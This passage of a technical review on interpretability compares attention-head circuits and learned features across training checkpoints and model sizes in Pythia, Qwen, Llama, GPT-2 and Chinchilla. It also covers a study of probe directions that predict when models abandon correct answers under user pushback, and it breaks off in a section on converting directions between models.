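Checkpoints from one training run should be easier to compare than random seeds, because head 5 at one step is the continuation of head 5 at an earlier step. The main study is Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. It uses the Pythia models, which each have 154 checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens of training. Tigges and colleagues extracted circuits from these checkpoints in models from 70M to 2.8B parameters, and tracked only behaviour in larger models, up to 12B.

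They chose four tasks that small models can do: the Mary and John task, completing a range of years, making a verb agree with its subject, and choosing a pronoun that fits a name ("So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" leads to "he"). For every task and checkpoint, they scored the edges with EAP-IG and searched for the smallest circuit that reached 80% of the whole model's performance.

Models of different sizes learned the tasks after similar amounts of text. Beyond a certain size, bigger models did not learn faster. On the Mary and John task, models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models were about as slow as the 160M model.

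The heads behind these abilities also appeared at similar points in training across models. In most models, induction heads and successor heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens. Successor heads promote the next item in a sequence (12 after 11, Friday after Thursday) and help with the years task. Name movers emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance on the Mary and John task. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn skills in order of how often those skills are useful for predicting the training data. If so, all Pythia models would learn the skills in the same order and at similar times whatever their size, because they are trained on the same data.

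### Heads change jobs

Some of these heads later lost their functions, but performance on the tasks hardly changed. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, head 9 in layer 5, lost that function towards the end of training, just as head 0 in layer 11 was acquiring it.

Rivière and Trott repeated their ablations at each training checkpoint of Pythia-14M. Ablating head 1 in layer 3 hurt the model's ability to separate the meanings of "lamb" mainly early in training, while ablating head 2 in the same layer hurt it mainly later. They call this "passing the baton". When they repeated the developmental analysis on nine seeds of Pythia-14M, the pattern of which heads specialised also varied from seed to seed.

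By the end of Pythia-160M's training, other heads have taken over as name movers, so ablating layer 4, head 6 of the finished model might have little effect on the Mary and John task. A researcher relying on a list of head numbers from an early checkpoint would then wrongly conclude that the model no longer has name movers.

### Testing whether the algorithm stayed the same

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the steps of the algorithm persist through these changes, but only for the Mary and John task, where researchers already understood the algorithm best. They first worked out the circuit in the fully trained models. It had the familiar three stages, plus copy suppression heads at the end, which lower the probability of a word that has already appeared if the model is about to predict it.

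They then measured, at each checkpoint, how much of each stage the known types of head account for:

- Of the direct effect that all heads have on the logit difference, how much comes from name movers and copy suppression heads?
- Of the effect that earlier heads have on the name movers, how much comes from S-inhibition heads?
- Of the effect that earlier heads have on the S-inhibition heads, how much comes from induction heads and duplicate token heads?

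They estimated these shares with path patching. For example, if ablating every earlier head's influence on the name movers changed the logit difference by 2.0, and ablating only the S-inhibition heads' influence changed it by 1.4, the second score would be 1.4/2.0, or 70%.

The scores don't depend on which particular heads are involved, because Tigges and colleagues identified the heads afresh at each checkpoint by testing what they do. A score can therefore stay the same when one head stops acting as a name mover and another starts. To find name movers, they passed names through each head's weights and checked whether the same name was among the five tokens that the head promoted most. A head counted as a name mover if it passed this test for more than 10% of the names and if ablating it lowered the logit difference.

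It mostly did. They ran the test on models from 160M to 2.8B parameters, using every checkpoint after the circuit had formed for the smallest model and about a third of the checkpoints for the others. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final stage, and none shifted dramatically even when individual heads changed roles.

Where a score is 55%, nearly half of the effect at that stage comes from heads that don't fit any of the expected types, and those heads could do something different at each checkpoint. The first score also combines name movers with copy suppression heads, so it wouldn't reveal a shift from copying the right name to suppressing the wrong one. The scores leave out MLP blocks.

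In the same test, the three stages were present in every model size from 160M to 2.8B, which is good evidence that the algorithm carries over between these sizes on this task. However, the 160M circuit uses induction heads but not duplicate token heads to detect the repeated name, while the larger models use both. Copy suppression heads help with the task in Pythia by suppressing "John", but interfere with it in GPT-2 small by suppressing "Mary".

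Xu's ablations in Pythia 1B seem to contradict all this, because removing the heads with the name mover pattern slightly improved performance. But Xu selected heads by where they attend, while Tigges and colleagues required them to copy names and to help with the task, so the two sets may contain different heads. If the disagreement comes from the selection, it is another reason to define a head's role by its effects.

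Tigges and colleagues studied only simple tasks in a single model family, and they think the result might differ on harder tasks, which allow a greater variety of algorithms. They also had only one training run per size, so they could compare checkpoints and sizes but not seeds.

### Circuit size and overlap

The circuits changed more than the algorithm did. Tigges and colleagues compared the heads and MLP blocks in each checkpoint's circuit with those at earlier checkpoints. Circuits in larger models tended to be more stable, with fewer sudden changes, but the circuit for pronouns changed considerably even late in training. On all four tasks, circuits grew more similar to the final one during training.

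Some of the differences in circuits between checkpoints may not reflect any change in the model, since Makou and colleagues found that repeated extractions from a single model also give different circuits. Tigges and colleagues did not report how closely repeated extractions agreed at each checkpoint, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the model itself.

He and colleagues avoid the problem by testing every combination of their candidate heads instead of estimating scores. In one of their language models, the number of heads needed to carry the answer 95% of the time went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training. So circuit size can fluctuate late in training even when measured exactly, though here too a small change in success rate could have moved the model across the 95% threshold. The circuit may not settle completely, but this doesn't contradict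 the finding that the algorithm persists.

Larger models also had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of components was 0.9 for the years, 0.72 for the Mary and John task and for verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. With only about six model sizes, the two lower figures could easily be due to chance. Tigges and colleagues think a bigger model spreads the same role over more heads, without necessarily making each head more specialised. An explanation that carries over to a larger model in the same family may therefore need to list more heads for each step.

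### Features that come and go

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) followed mechanisms through training by tracking features instead of attention heads. They used crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that learn one shared dictionary for several models or checkpoints. They studied the middle layer of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters.

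To see when a feature matters for a task, they estimated how much removing it would hurt performance at each checkpoint, and divided each effect by the total:

$$\text{share}_c=\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'}|\mathrm{IE}_{c'}|}$$

Here $\mathrm{IE}_c$ is the estimated effect at checkpoint $c$. The table gives some of the shares for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

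| The feature responds to | 1B tokens | 4B tokens | 286B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The word piece "man", as in "man" or "manned" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the important features often detect particular word pieces, while later ones correspond more to grammatical categories. Pythia-1B's accuracy on agreement rose from near chance to above 90% by 4 billion tokens and then stayed stable, but the features the model relied on kept changing. An explanation based on the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens would have missed the preposition feature almost entirely.

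Similarly, OLMo's accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion training tokens, while its middle-layer activations kept shifting up to 3 trillion tokens.

A feature with a share of 0.99 may still have a small effect, and a feature can lose share just because its effect was larger at another checkpoint. The "man" feature may really have disappeared and returned, or the approximation used to estimate the effects may have made it appear to. Dictionaries also vary with the random seed used to train them. Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders from three seeds and found that they reproduced the activations consistently, but this is a weaker check than finding the same features each time.

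The changes in features don't contradict Tigges and colleagues' findings. Subject–verb agreement was one of their four tasks, but they tested whether the algorithm persists on only one of them, the Mary and John sentences. Nobody has shown that the algorithm for agreement stays the same while its features change.

### Dating and rechecking an explanation

An explanation should state which checkpoint it was found in and, if the model was trained with several seeds, which seed. For example, the claim that Pythia-160M has a name mover at layer 4, head 6 is true after 10 billion tokens of training but false after 100 billion. The available evidence suggests that the more general claim, that the model uses name movers, S-inhibition heads and heads that detect repetition, is true at both checkpoints.

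When a newer checkpoint arrives, the researcher should score all the heads for the role, ablate the ones that now score highest, and use path patching to check that they still pass information to the next step, rather than only ablating the old heads again. If no head fits the role, or if the known types of head account for much less of the effect than before, the algorithm itself may have changed. This check is needed even when accuracy is stable, particularly for anyone who plans to monitor a specific head or feature.

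A researcher can first check whether a model trained from a second seed shows the same behaviour on the same prompts. If it does, the researcher can look in it for attention heads with a similar function at about the same depth, and test them by intervention. Three or four seeds are enough to show that a claim holds in only one of them, but too few to estimate how often it holds in general.

Many families have only one training run at each size, so their larger and smaller models differ in random starting weights as well as size. A difference between them could come from either. When a suite such as PolyPythias offers several seeds of the smaller model, a researcher can at least measure how much the explanation varies between seeds before attributing a difference to size.

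## Compare circuits across model sizes

A researcher can't run the source model's circuit directly in a larger model of the family, but has to find the circuit again in the target model and then decide whether it is the same one. The comparison takes four steps:

1. Give both models the same prompts and confirm that both can do the task.
2. Search the target model from scratch, with the same method and settings as before, and ignore the source model's head numbers. Search with one set of prompts and confirm the result on another.
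3. Match components by what they do and by which components they read from and write to. Then compare their relative depth.
4. Ablate or patch the matched components in the target model. As controls, ablate other components in the same layers, and measure how much each ablation harms the model on ordinary text.

Finding important heads in both models is only the second step. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* used the same search to find important heads in GPT-2 small and DistilGPT2, a smaller relative with six layers instead of twelve. In both models, ablating the selected heads hurt performance on a copying task more than ablating comparable heads did, and the effect held on new prompts. The selected heads in DistilGPT2 were in layers 0, 3 and 5, at different positions from those in GPT-2 small. The paper presents these results as evidence that the search works in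 both models, not that the heads have the same roles.

### When the smaller models fail the task

Chinchilla, the largest model with a published detailed circuit of this kind, illustrates why behaviour comes first. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how this 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, which has 80 layers of 64 attention heads each, answers multiple-choice exam questions with the letter A, B, C or D.

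On multiple-choice questions, Chinchilla 70B chose the right letter 68% of the time. The 7B and 1B models scored 26% and 25%, about what guessing gives. The 7B model did a little better (32%) when it was scored on the text of the answers instead of the letters. In a version that needed no knowledge, where the model only had to give the letter next to a specified token, again only the 70B model beat chance. The smaller models apparently couldn't match an answer to its letter, so they had no working circuit for this step to compare with the large model's.

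In the 70B model, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks) accounted for 80% of the direct effect in favour of the right letter. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance. Some heads carry information from the text of the correct answer to the end of the prompt. Others, the "correct letter" heads, use that information to attend to the matching letter and copy that letter into the output.

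Lieberum and colleagues then tried to identify what information the correct letter heads use. They compressed the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance, and guessed that these dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "second item". But when they replaced A to D with random letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The standard methods worked at 70B, but the explanation was incomplete even for the source model. A test with different labels could therefore fail in another model for the same reason, even if the two models work the same way.

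### Comparing two numbers

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) compared six models on questions like "Is 1923 > 1987?" They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right word, "Yes" or "No", a higher logit than the wrong one. All six models could do the task, scoring at least 98% on 1,000 questions. To find the important attention heads, they used activation patching, with the two numbers swapped in the corrupt prompt.

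The table lists the strongest heads for four-digit numbers. A head's effect is the share of the gap between the corrupt and clean runs that patching the head closes. Relative depth is the layer number divided by the number of layers.

| Model | Layers | Strongest heads (effect) | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | Layer 24, heads 5 (0.37) and 7 (0.20) | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | Layer 18, head 15 (0.22) | 64% |
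| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | Layer 17, heads 1 (0.32) and 11 (0.28) | 61% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | Layer 22, head 5 (0.33) | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 32 | Layer 15, head 4 (0.23) | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 42 | Layer 25, head 8 (0.08) | 60% |

In all four Qwen models, these heads seem to write the answer. Using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, Bhardia and colleagues found that the heads' outputs formed separate clusters for "Yes" and "No" prompts. The residual stream had no such clusters at the input to the heads' layer, but did in later layers. Adding a multiple of the main direction to a head's output shifted the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" roughly in proportion to that multiple, and often reversed the answer.

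Heads with the same role therefore appear at nearly the same relative depth in the Qwen models, although their layer and head numbers differ. Relative depth alone would not identify this role, since Gemma's strongest head is also 60% of the way through the model. In Qwen2.5-3B, the same two heads were also the strongest for two-digit and eight-digit numbers, which makes it less likely that they stood out only because of the particular prompts used.

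The number of heads is harder to interpret. Bhardia and colleagues report two main heads in Qwen2.5-3B and one in Qwen3-4B. But Qwen3-4B's second-strongest head, in layer 23, has an effect of 0.17, about half that of the strongest, and the ratio in Qwen2.5-3B is almost the same. The main difference is that the two strongest heads are in the same layer in Qwen2.5-3B and in adjacent layers in Qwen3-4B.

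Path patching revealed an earlier part of the circuit. In Qwen2.5-3B, head 12 in layer 20 feeds both of the main heads, with effects of 0.15 and 0.10. One of the main heads then feeds a neuron that promotes "Yes", and the other feeds a neuron that promotes "No". In Qwen3-1.7B, head 9 in layer 15 feeds both main heads, with effects of 0.25 and 0.15.

Bhardia and colleagues describe this branching structure as consistent across all their Qwen models, but their tables support it in only two. The strongest route into Qwen2.5-7B's main head has an effect of 0.04 and starts in layer 0. For Qwen3-4B, the table lists routes through head 6 of layer 22, although the main head is head 5, and none of the effects exceeds 0.02. (The text also identifies Qwen2.5-7B's main head as head 5, while the tables and figures show head 15.) There is therefore much better evidence for a shared role than for a shared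 circuit.

Llama and Gemma seem to process the comparison earlier. In Llama, the residual stream separates the two answers by layer 13, before the strongest head in layer 15. In Gemma, partial separation starts around layer 18, seven layers before the strongest head. Bhardia and colleagues infer that the work is spread over more components. Llama's strongest head has 2.6 times the effect of the next one, compared with 1.7 times in Qwen2.5-7B, so their further claim that no head stands out as clearly as in Qwen is true of Gemma but not of Llama.

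The case that Llama differs therefore depends on the principal component analysis, and a plot of the two main components can miss information that lies along a direction with little variation. Attention heads also move information between tokens, so the Qwen heads might be carrying a result computed at an earlier token. Fitting a probe at every layer and token would help to settle both questions.

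### A bottleneck in the first layer

Venkatesh found a much larger change within one family, Qwen2.5. For factual recall, such as completing "The capital of France is", ablating attention in layer 0 cut accuracy by 36.4% in the 0.5B model, 97.2% in the 1.5B model and 92.8% in the 7B model. Venkatesh calls this change a phase transition between 0.5B and 1.5B parameters, but three sizes are too few to tell whether it is sudden or gradual. The most important head for the Mary and John sentences was in layer 23 of the 0.5B model, its last layer, but in layer 0 of the two larger models.

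Venkatesh also ablated heads in order of importance and counted how many it took to remove 80% of each model's performance. For factual recall, he used both the facts that each model could recall and the smaller set that every model in its family could recall.

| Task | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John sentences | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
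| Copying random tokens | over 20 | 22 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Facts the model knows | 135 | 36 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Facts all sizes know | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As Pythia models get larger, their circuits spread out on some tasks and become more concentrated on others. For factual recall, the direction depends on which facts the researcher chooses. In Pythia-6.9B, four ablations are enough for the facts the model knows, but the easier facts shared across model sizes take 93. If researchers test each model on the prompts it gets right, a difference between sizes can therefore come from the different prompts.

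In the copying row, the number of heads needed rises from Pythia-1.4B to Pythia-6.9B, but their share of all heads falls from 5.7% to 2.7%, because the models have 384 and 1,024 heads respectively. Pythia-160M can't do this task, so its entry isn't evidence about a circuit. Counts from other studies also vary with the method. Makou and colleagues identified 25 heads in Pythia-1.4B with the induction attention pattern, which is close to Venkatesh's 22. When *Spectral Probe-Circuits* screened every head in Pythia-410M, it found an induction circuit of 11 heads, compared with three in Pythia-1B. But Pythia-1B has only 128 heads, a third as many as Pythia-410M, so the shares are closer, at 2.9% for Pythia-410M and 2.3% for Pythia-1B.

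Venkatesh's study is a single-author preprint that is also listed on the ICML conference website. Its account of the smallest Qwen model is inconsistent. The table gives one ablation for factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but the text at one point gives eight. If the table is right, all three sizes have a single bottleneck and only its location changes, but if the text is right, factual recall is also more concentrated in the larger models. The text also attributes the 97.2% drop to a single key-value head, while a table caption attributes it to all the attention heads in layer 0.

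In Qwen, "one head" may mean a whole group of query heads. For factual recall, the paper lists head 7 in the 0.5B model, head 6 in the 1.5B model and head 0 in the 7B model as the most important. Each is the first query head in a group that shares a key-value head. This would happen if the program ablated the shared key-value head, gave every query head in the group the same score, and reported the first. One ablation in the 1.5B model would then disable half the attention heads in a layer, whereas one ablation in Pythia disables a single head.

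Venkatesh attributes the contrast between Pythia and Qwen2.5 to grouped-query attention, but acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The factual prompts differed too, with questions for Qwen and unfinished sentences for Pythia. These confounds matter less for the comparison among Qwen sizes, which all use grouped-query attention.

### Does the first layer do this task or every task?

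A larger problem for the Qwen comparison is that ablating layer 0 may damage the model in general. Every later layer depends on layer 0's output, and Venkatesh zeroed the heads' values instead of replacing them with averages. As a control, he ablated randomly chosen heads in the middle layers and found no damage, but this doesn't rule out general damage from ablating layer 0. He reports no measurements on ordinary text. Layer 0 was a bottleneck for both facts and names, which suggests that its function is not specific to either.

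Other researchers have found heads of this kind. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "universal heads" in all the Llama models tested and in two Qwen models, usually in the first or second layer. Ablating them harmed performance on many unrelated tasks. Without one such head, Llama 3.1 8B answered every problem in a programming test with the same function, which checks whether a number is prime.

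One of Venkatesh's results doesn't look like general damage. After the ablation, Qwen2.5-1.5B had a logit difference of −1.03 on the Mary and John task, which means it scored the wrong name clearly higher than the right one. A model that had lost all information about the sentence should score the two names about equally. But the wrong name, "John", occurs twice in the sentence, and a damaged model might score it higher for that reason alone.

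Studies with other methods don't find a circuit made up of just one head in layer 0. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) used activation patching to search the 364 heads and MLP blocks of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B. On four of five Mary and John prompts, a set of up to six components recovered at least 96% of the effect, but on the fifth the search reached only 67%. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) found that the attention part of Llama 3.1 8B's circuit for this task is in layers 14 to 17, 23 to 27 and 30 to 31. Llama 3.1 8B also uses grouped-query attention, so that design alone doesn't explain a circuit in layer 0.

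These results may all be correct. Patching detects only components that behave differently in the clean and corrupt runs. If a layer-0 head produces the same necessary output on both prompts, swapping that output changes nothing, but ablating the head ruins the answer. Venkatesh's results are reasonable evidence that the larger Qwen2.5 models depend more heavily on layer-0 attention, but they don't show that these models recall facts by different steps.

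### A mechanism that develops with size

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) provides better evidence of a change in mechanism. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 14B, prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected ending is "an accountant", so the model has to represent "accountant" before it can choose "an" over "a". The 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a". The 4B and 8B models sometimes chose "an" correctly, and the 14B model did so in more than 80% of the cases where "an" was correct.

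Hanna and Ameisen traced the mechanism using transcoders, auxiliary networks that replace a model's MLP blocks and express their computation as a small number of active features. In Qwen3-14B, a feature for accounting becomes active at "is". It activates features that promote words beginning with "acc", and these activate features that promote "an". They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or responded to it in at least five of its ten strongest examples.

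Two interventions confirmed that these features affect whether a model produces "an". Setting the planning features to zero made "an" less likely on prompts that the model had completed correctly. Multiplying their activation by five made "an" much more likely on prompts that it had got wrong, while doing the same to randomly chosen features did not. The interventions had almost no effect where "a" was correct, probably because a model can choose the more common word by default.

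The interventions also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so these models probably use a similar mechanism, but less reliably. Far fewer planning features were active when they wrongly chose "a" than when they succeeded. The two smallest models seldom had any active planning features. An explanation of the 14B model's behaviour would therefore apply to some prompts in the 4B model and hardly any in the 1.7B model.

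The smaller models failed even on some prompts where they could calculate the answer. For example, they completed "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "are 1 dog" because they did not use the planned number to choose the verb.

Each model has its own transcoder, so a poor one could fail to capture a small model's planning features. But the small models also fail at the task, as we would expect if they lacked the mechanism.

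Hanna and Ameisen also asked the models to complete rhyming couplets. In the larger models, features that detect the approaching end of a line cause attention to return to the end of the previous line and retrieve the rhyming sound. When the researchers replaced that sound with another, the 8B and 14B models often switched to the new rhyme. But the words leading up to the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words did. Even the 14B model showed little sign of choosing earlier words to suit the rhyme, so a finding about how it plans "an accountant" does not extend to how it plans a line of verse.

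### Syllogisms in four sizes of GPT-2

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, started with a mid-sized model and then examined smaller and larger ones. Their prompts have the form "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and the model should give C a higher probability than B. They chose GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters, because accuracy rose sharply between GPT-2 small and medium.

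In GPT-2 medium, some early heads make the model more likely to repeat the first premise and answer B. Induction heads detect that B has occurred twice, and head 10 in layer 11 uses their signal to suppress B. Later heads carry the information to the end of the prompt, where the model answers C. Ablating the circuit reduced performance, and running it without the other heads restored the full model's performance.

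Kim and colleagues then repeated the patching in GPT-2 small, large and XL, and found a similar pattern of suppression in all three. One of the patching patterns was reversed in GPT-2 small, which they attribute to the model's low accuracy. In the larger models, more heads contributed, and in more complicated ways. GPT-2 XL got worse on letters and better on real words, which leads Kim and colleagues to suggest that knowledge of the world interferes more as models grow. They did not repeat the ablation tests they ran in GPT-2 medium, so the comparison is stronger evidence that information flows similarly across sizes than that the circuit is identical.

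They also looked at other families. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B both had a pattern compatible with GPT-2 medium's, but the first preferred C on 99% of the letter prompts and the second on only 30%. A model can therefore have a familiar pattern of activations and still get the answer wrong. Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1.5B both got all the letter prompts right, and both suppressed B at the last token of the prompt instead of at C. Venkatesh reports a reorganisation for factual recall between these two sizes, but it does not seem to change how the models do every task.

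### Addition with different numbers of digits

*Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (Sun, Sun and Shepard, 2024) reports that Gemma-2-2B changes the algorithm it uses for addition as the numbers get longer. Two models of different sizes could therefore appear to use different algorithms only because they were tested on numbers of different lengths.

Sun and colleagues divided addition problems into 64 classes by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. For each class, they patched every attention head and recorded how much this restored the right answer. The important heads fell into three broad groups, one for numbers of equal length, one for problems with a single-digit number, and one for all other problems. Many of the important heads for numbers of equal length were in layers 14 to 17, while those in the last group were spread throughout the model.

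Their definition counts any large change of circuit as a change of algorithm. If $\mathrm{alg}(m,t)$ is the smallest circuit that explains how model $m$ does task $t$, and $\rho$ measures the distance between circuits, a phase transition between tasks $t$ and $t'$ occurs when

$$\rho\big(\mathrm{alg}(m,t'),\,\mathrm{alg}(m,t)\big)\ge\varepsilon$$

for some chosen threshold $\varepsilon$. But different sets of heads can carry out the same steps, as Makou and colleagues found for copying. Sun and colleagues offer hypotheses about the steps in each group and leave the job of working them out to later research. Gemma-2-2B also made more mistakes on longer numbers, so some of the heads may differ because the model was failing.

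A comparison of addition in two model sizes should therefore use the same digit lengths in both and report each length separately. Using only problems that both models solve would remove another source of difference. Digit length may matter less for the task of comparing two numbers, because the same heads ranked highest at every length in Qwen2.5-3B.

### What differs most often

Individual components differ in every comparison between model sizes. This is the least informative difference, because researchers should expect it even when the mechanism is the same.

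The number of important heads also changes in most of the studies, but in no consistent direction. Of the measurements compared, this number depends most on the researcher's choices. Researchers who claim that a larger model has a more concentrated circuit should at least report the share of heads as well as the number, and use the same unit of ablation in both models.

Location is more stable across model sizes when measured as relative depth, as the number comparisons in Qwen show, but there are exceptions besides Venkatesh's. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) lists, for each of two Qwen2.5 models, the eight heads that matter most when the models follow the text in their prompt. In the 1.5B model, the most important head is in layer 8 of 28, and the other seven are scattered from layer 2 to layer 27. In the 3B model, two are in layer 5 of 36, and the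 other six are between layers 19 and 24. Each model's list stayed nearly the same in its further-trained versions, so the difference between sizes is unlikely to be just noise in the search.

Evidence that the algorithm changes with model size is the rarest kind. Tigges and colleagues found the same three stages for the Mary and John task from Pythia-160M to 2.8B, and the syllogism results also suggest a shared algorithm. The planning study is the clearest counterexample, but its smaller models mostly lack the mechanism and fail the task. None of these studies convincingly shows two sizes of one language model doing a task well by different steps. The lack of such a case is weaker evidence for a shared algorithm than it seems, because few studies work out the steps in more than one size.

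A circuit found in one model can help predict the circuit in a related model. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) uses a learned mapping from a small model's components to a larger model's to predict the larger model's circuit. Across six tasks, the predicted circuits were often faithful, and sometimes more faithful than circuits found by scoring the larger model's components directly. The predictions worked best from the 1B to the 3B Llama model, and worse for larger gaps in size and for Qwen2.5. If the Llama models are the Llama 3.2 versions, which Meta pruned from the same 8B model, their shared origin may explain part of the success.

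Comparisons within a family are scarce above 8 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen describe their study as the largest feature-circuit study of open models, and it stops at 14B. They tested only the behaviour of Qwen3-32B, because the transcoders they used did not cover it. The Chinchilla circuit comes from a much larger model, but the smaller models in that family could not do the task, so they had no circuit for it to be compared with. A researcher who wants to apply a circuit from an 8B model to a 70B one therefore has little direct evidence about whether it will transfer.

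## Compare and convert directions across model sizes

A researcher who has found a direction for a concept in Qwen2.5-3B can't directly remove it from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, because the two models' residual streams differ in width and arrangement. The researcher can instead repeat the search in the 7B model, which tests whether it has a comparable direction, or convert the 3B model's direction into the 7B model's activation space. Conversion always produces some vector, even if the 7B model doesn't represent the concept, so the researcher still has to test what the vector does there.

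### Searching for the same direction in eight models

Aamir and Bin Adil looked for the capitulation direction separately in five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5B to 14B parameters, and in 1B, 3B and 8B Llama models. They gave every model the same 568 trivia questions. After the model answered, the user expressed simple doubt, cited an authority, got upset or said that other people disagreed. Each type of objection had five wordings. A Claude model graded the replies and agreed with one of the researchers on 81% of a sample of 200.

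Aamir and Bin Adil compared flips with holds on the same question so that the direction would not just separate hard questions from easy ones. They tested the direction by leaving out one question at a time, fitting it on the others, and scoring the activations for the question they had left out.

They summarised these scores with AUROC. Suppose two flips score 3 and 1, and two holds score 2 and 0. The flip scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a flip and a hold, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same number to all of them doesn't change it, which will be useful when converting probes.

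Under a rule set before data collection, a direction counted as usable only if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and also exceeded a threshold from shuffled labels (the mean of 20 shuffles plus two standard deviations). The table gives the result at each model's best layer. A recovery is a wrong answer that the model corrects after an objection.

| Model | Questions with both outcomes | AUROC | Shuffled-label threshold | Flip rate | Recovery rate |
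|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17 | 0.678 | 0.686 | 17.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | 0.580 | 31.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66 | 0.617 | 0.572 | 23.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75 | 0.778 | 0.574 | 18.3% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61 | 0.720 | 0.618 | 15.1% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 84 | 0.569 | 0.559 | 34.6% | 9.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84 | 0.655 | 0.603 | 44.2% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 0.710 | 0.602 | 31.9% | 33.3% |

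Only the three models larger than 3B reached 0.70. Every model except the smallest scored higher with the real labels than with shuffled ones, so the smaller models contain a weak signal. The result for Qwen2.5-0.5B means little because it is based on 17 questions.

As a positive control, Aamir and Bin Adil used the same procedure to find a direction that separates prompts with an objection from prompts without one. The AUROC was 1.000 in all eight models, which rules out a broken procedure. But an objection is explicit in the text, so the control doesn't show that the procedure could find a weak direction in a small model.

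The paper gives no confidence intervals for the AUROCs. Llama 3.1 8B passed the threshold by only 0.010 and could easily have failed with another sample of questions. The increase from 0.617 to 0.778 between Qwen2.5-3B and 7B is harder to attribute to chance.

Some of the signal may come from the wording of the objections. Each question got one objection of each type, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different types. Qwen2.5-7B flipped after simple doubt but not after an emotional objection on 49 questions, and did the reverse on only 15. A direction that only detected simple doubt would therefore predict flips with some success. Aamir and Bin Adil checked this by fitting a separate direction for each type of objection. These directions had positive cosine similarities with one another in every model, so wording is probably not the main signal. Qwen2.5-1.5B also reacted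 unevenly to the two types (37 questions against 15) and still scored only 0.632.

### Predicting flips, causing flips and flipping less

Ablating the direction reduced the flip rate by 4.8 points in Qwen2.5-7B but did not reduce it in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's flip rate rose by 1.4 points (95% interval −2.0 to +4.8), so a reduction as large as Qwen's is unlikely. However, the software used for ablation made Llama fall into repetitive loops in 13% of cases, whether or not the direction was ablated.

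Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that directions well above the 0.70 bar are the ones that affect behaviour, but they tested only three models, so the evidence is only suggestive. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose direction failed the bar, runs from a fall of 5.9 points to a rise of 2.1, which includes the effect they found in the 7B model. They also planned to ablate the direction in Qwen2.5-14B but didn't because of a spending limit.

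The models' behaviour changed more smoothly with size than the AUROC did. In the smallest Qwen model, the flip rate was 5.0 times the recovery rate. The ratio fell with each larger model, to 0.7 at 14B. In the Llama models it fell from 3.6 to 1.0. Aamir and Bin Adil infer that the change in behaviour and the jump in AUROC are probably separate, but don't explain why they differ.

The table suggests one reason. The ratio fell mainly because recoveries became more common, while Qwen's flip rate rose and then returned to about where it started. The direction comes only from answers that were correct at first, so we have no reason to expect it to track recoveries. A model's flip rate can also change without changing how well its activations predict which answers will flip.

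The jump appears only in Qwen. The AUROC rose gradually across the Llama models, but Meta made the 1B and 3B models from the 8B one, so these three models are not independent evidence about size. The 14B model flipped only 123 times, which leaves less data for estimating the direction, so its lower score does not show that the signal weakens again.

The study is a preprint by two independent researchers and covers only short factual questions, but it is a good reason not to assume that a direction found in Qwen2.5-7B has a usable counterpart in the 3B model. The 14B model does have a direction that predicts flips, but nobody has reported whether removing it changes anything.

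### Two rules for converting a direction

To convert a direction from model $A$ to model $B$, a researcher first runs the same texts through both and records their activations, $h_A$ and $h_B$, at one layer of each. The next step is to fit an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus an offset, in each direction:

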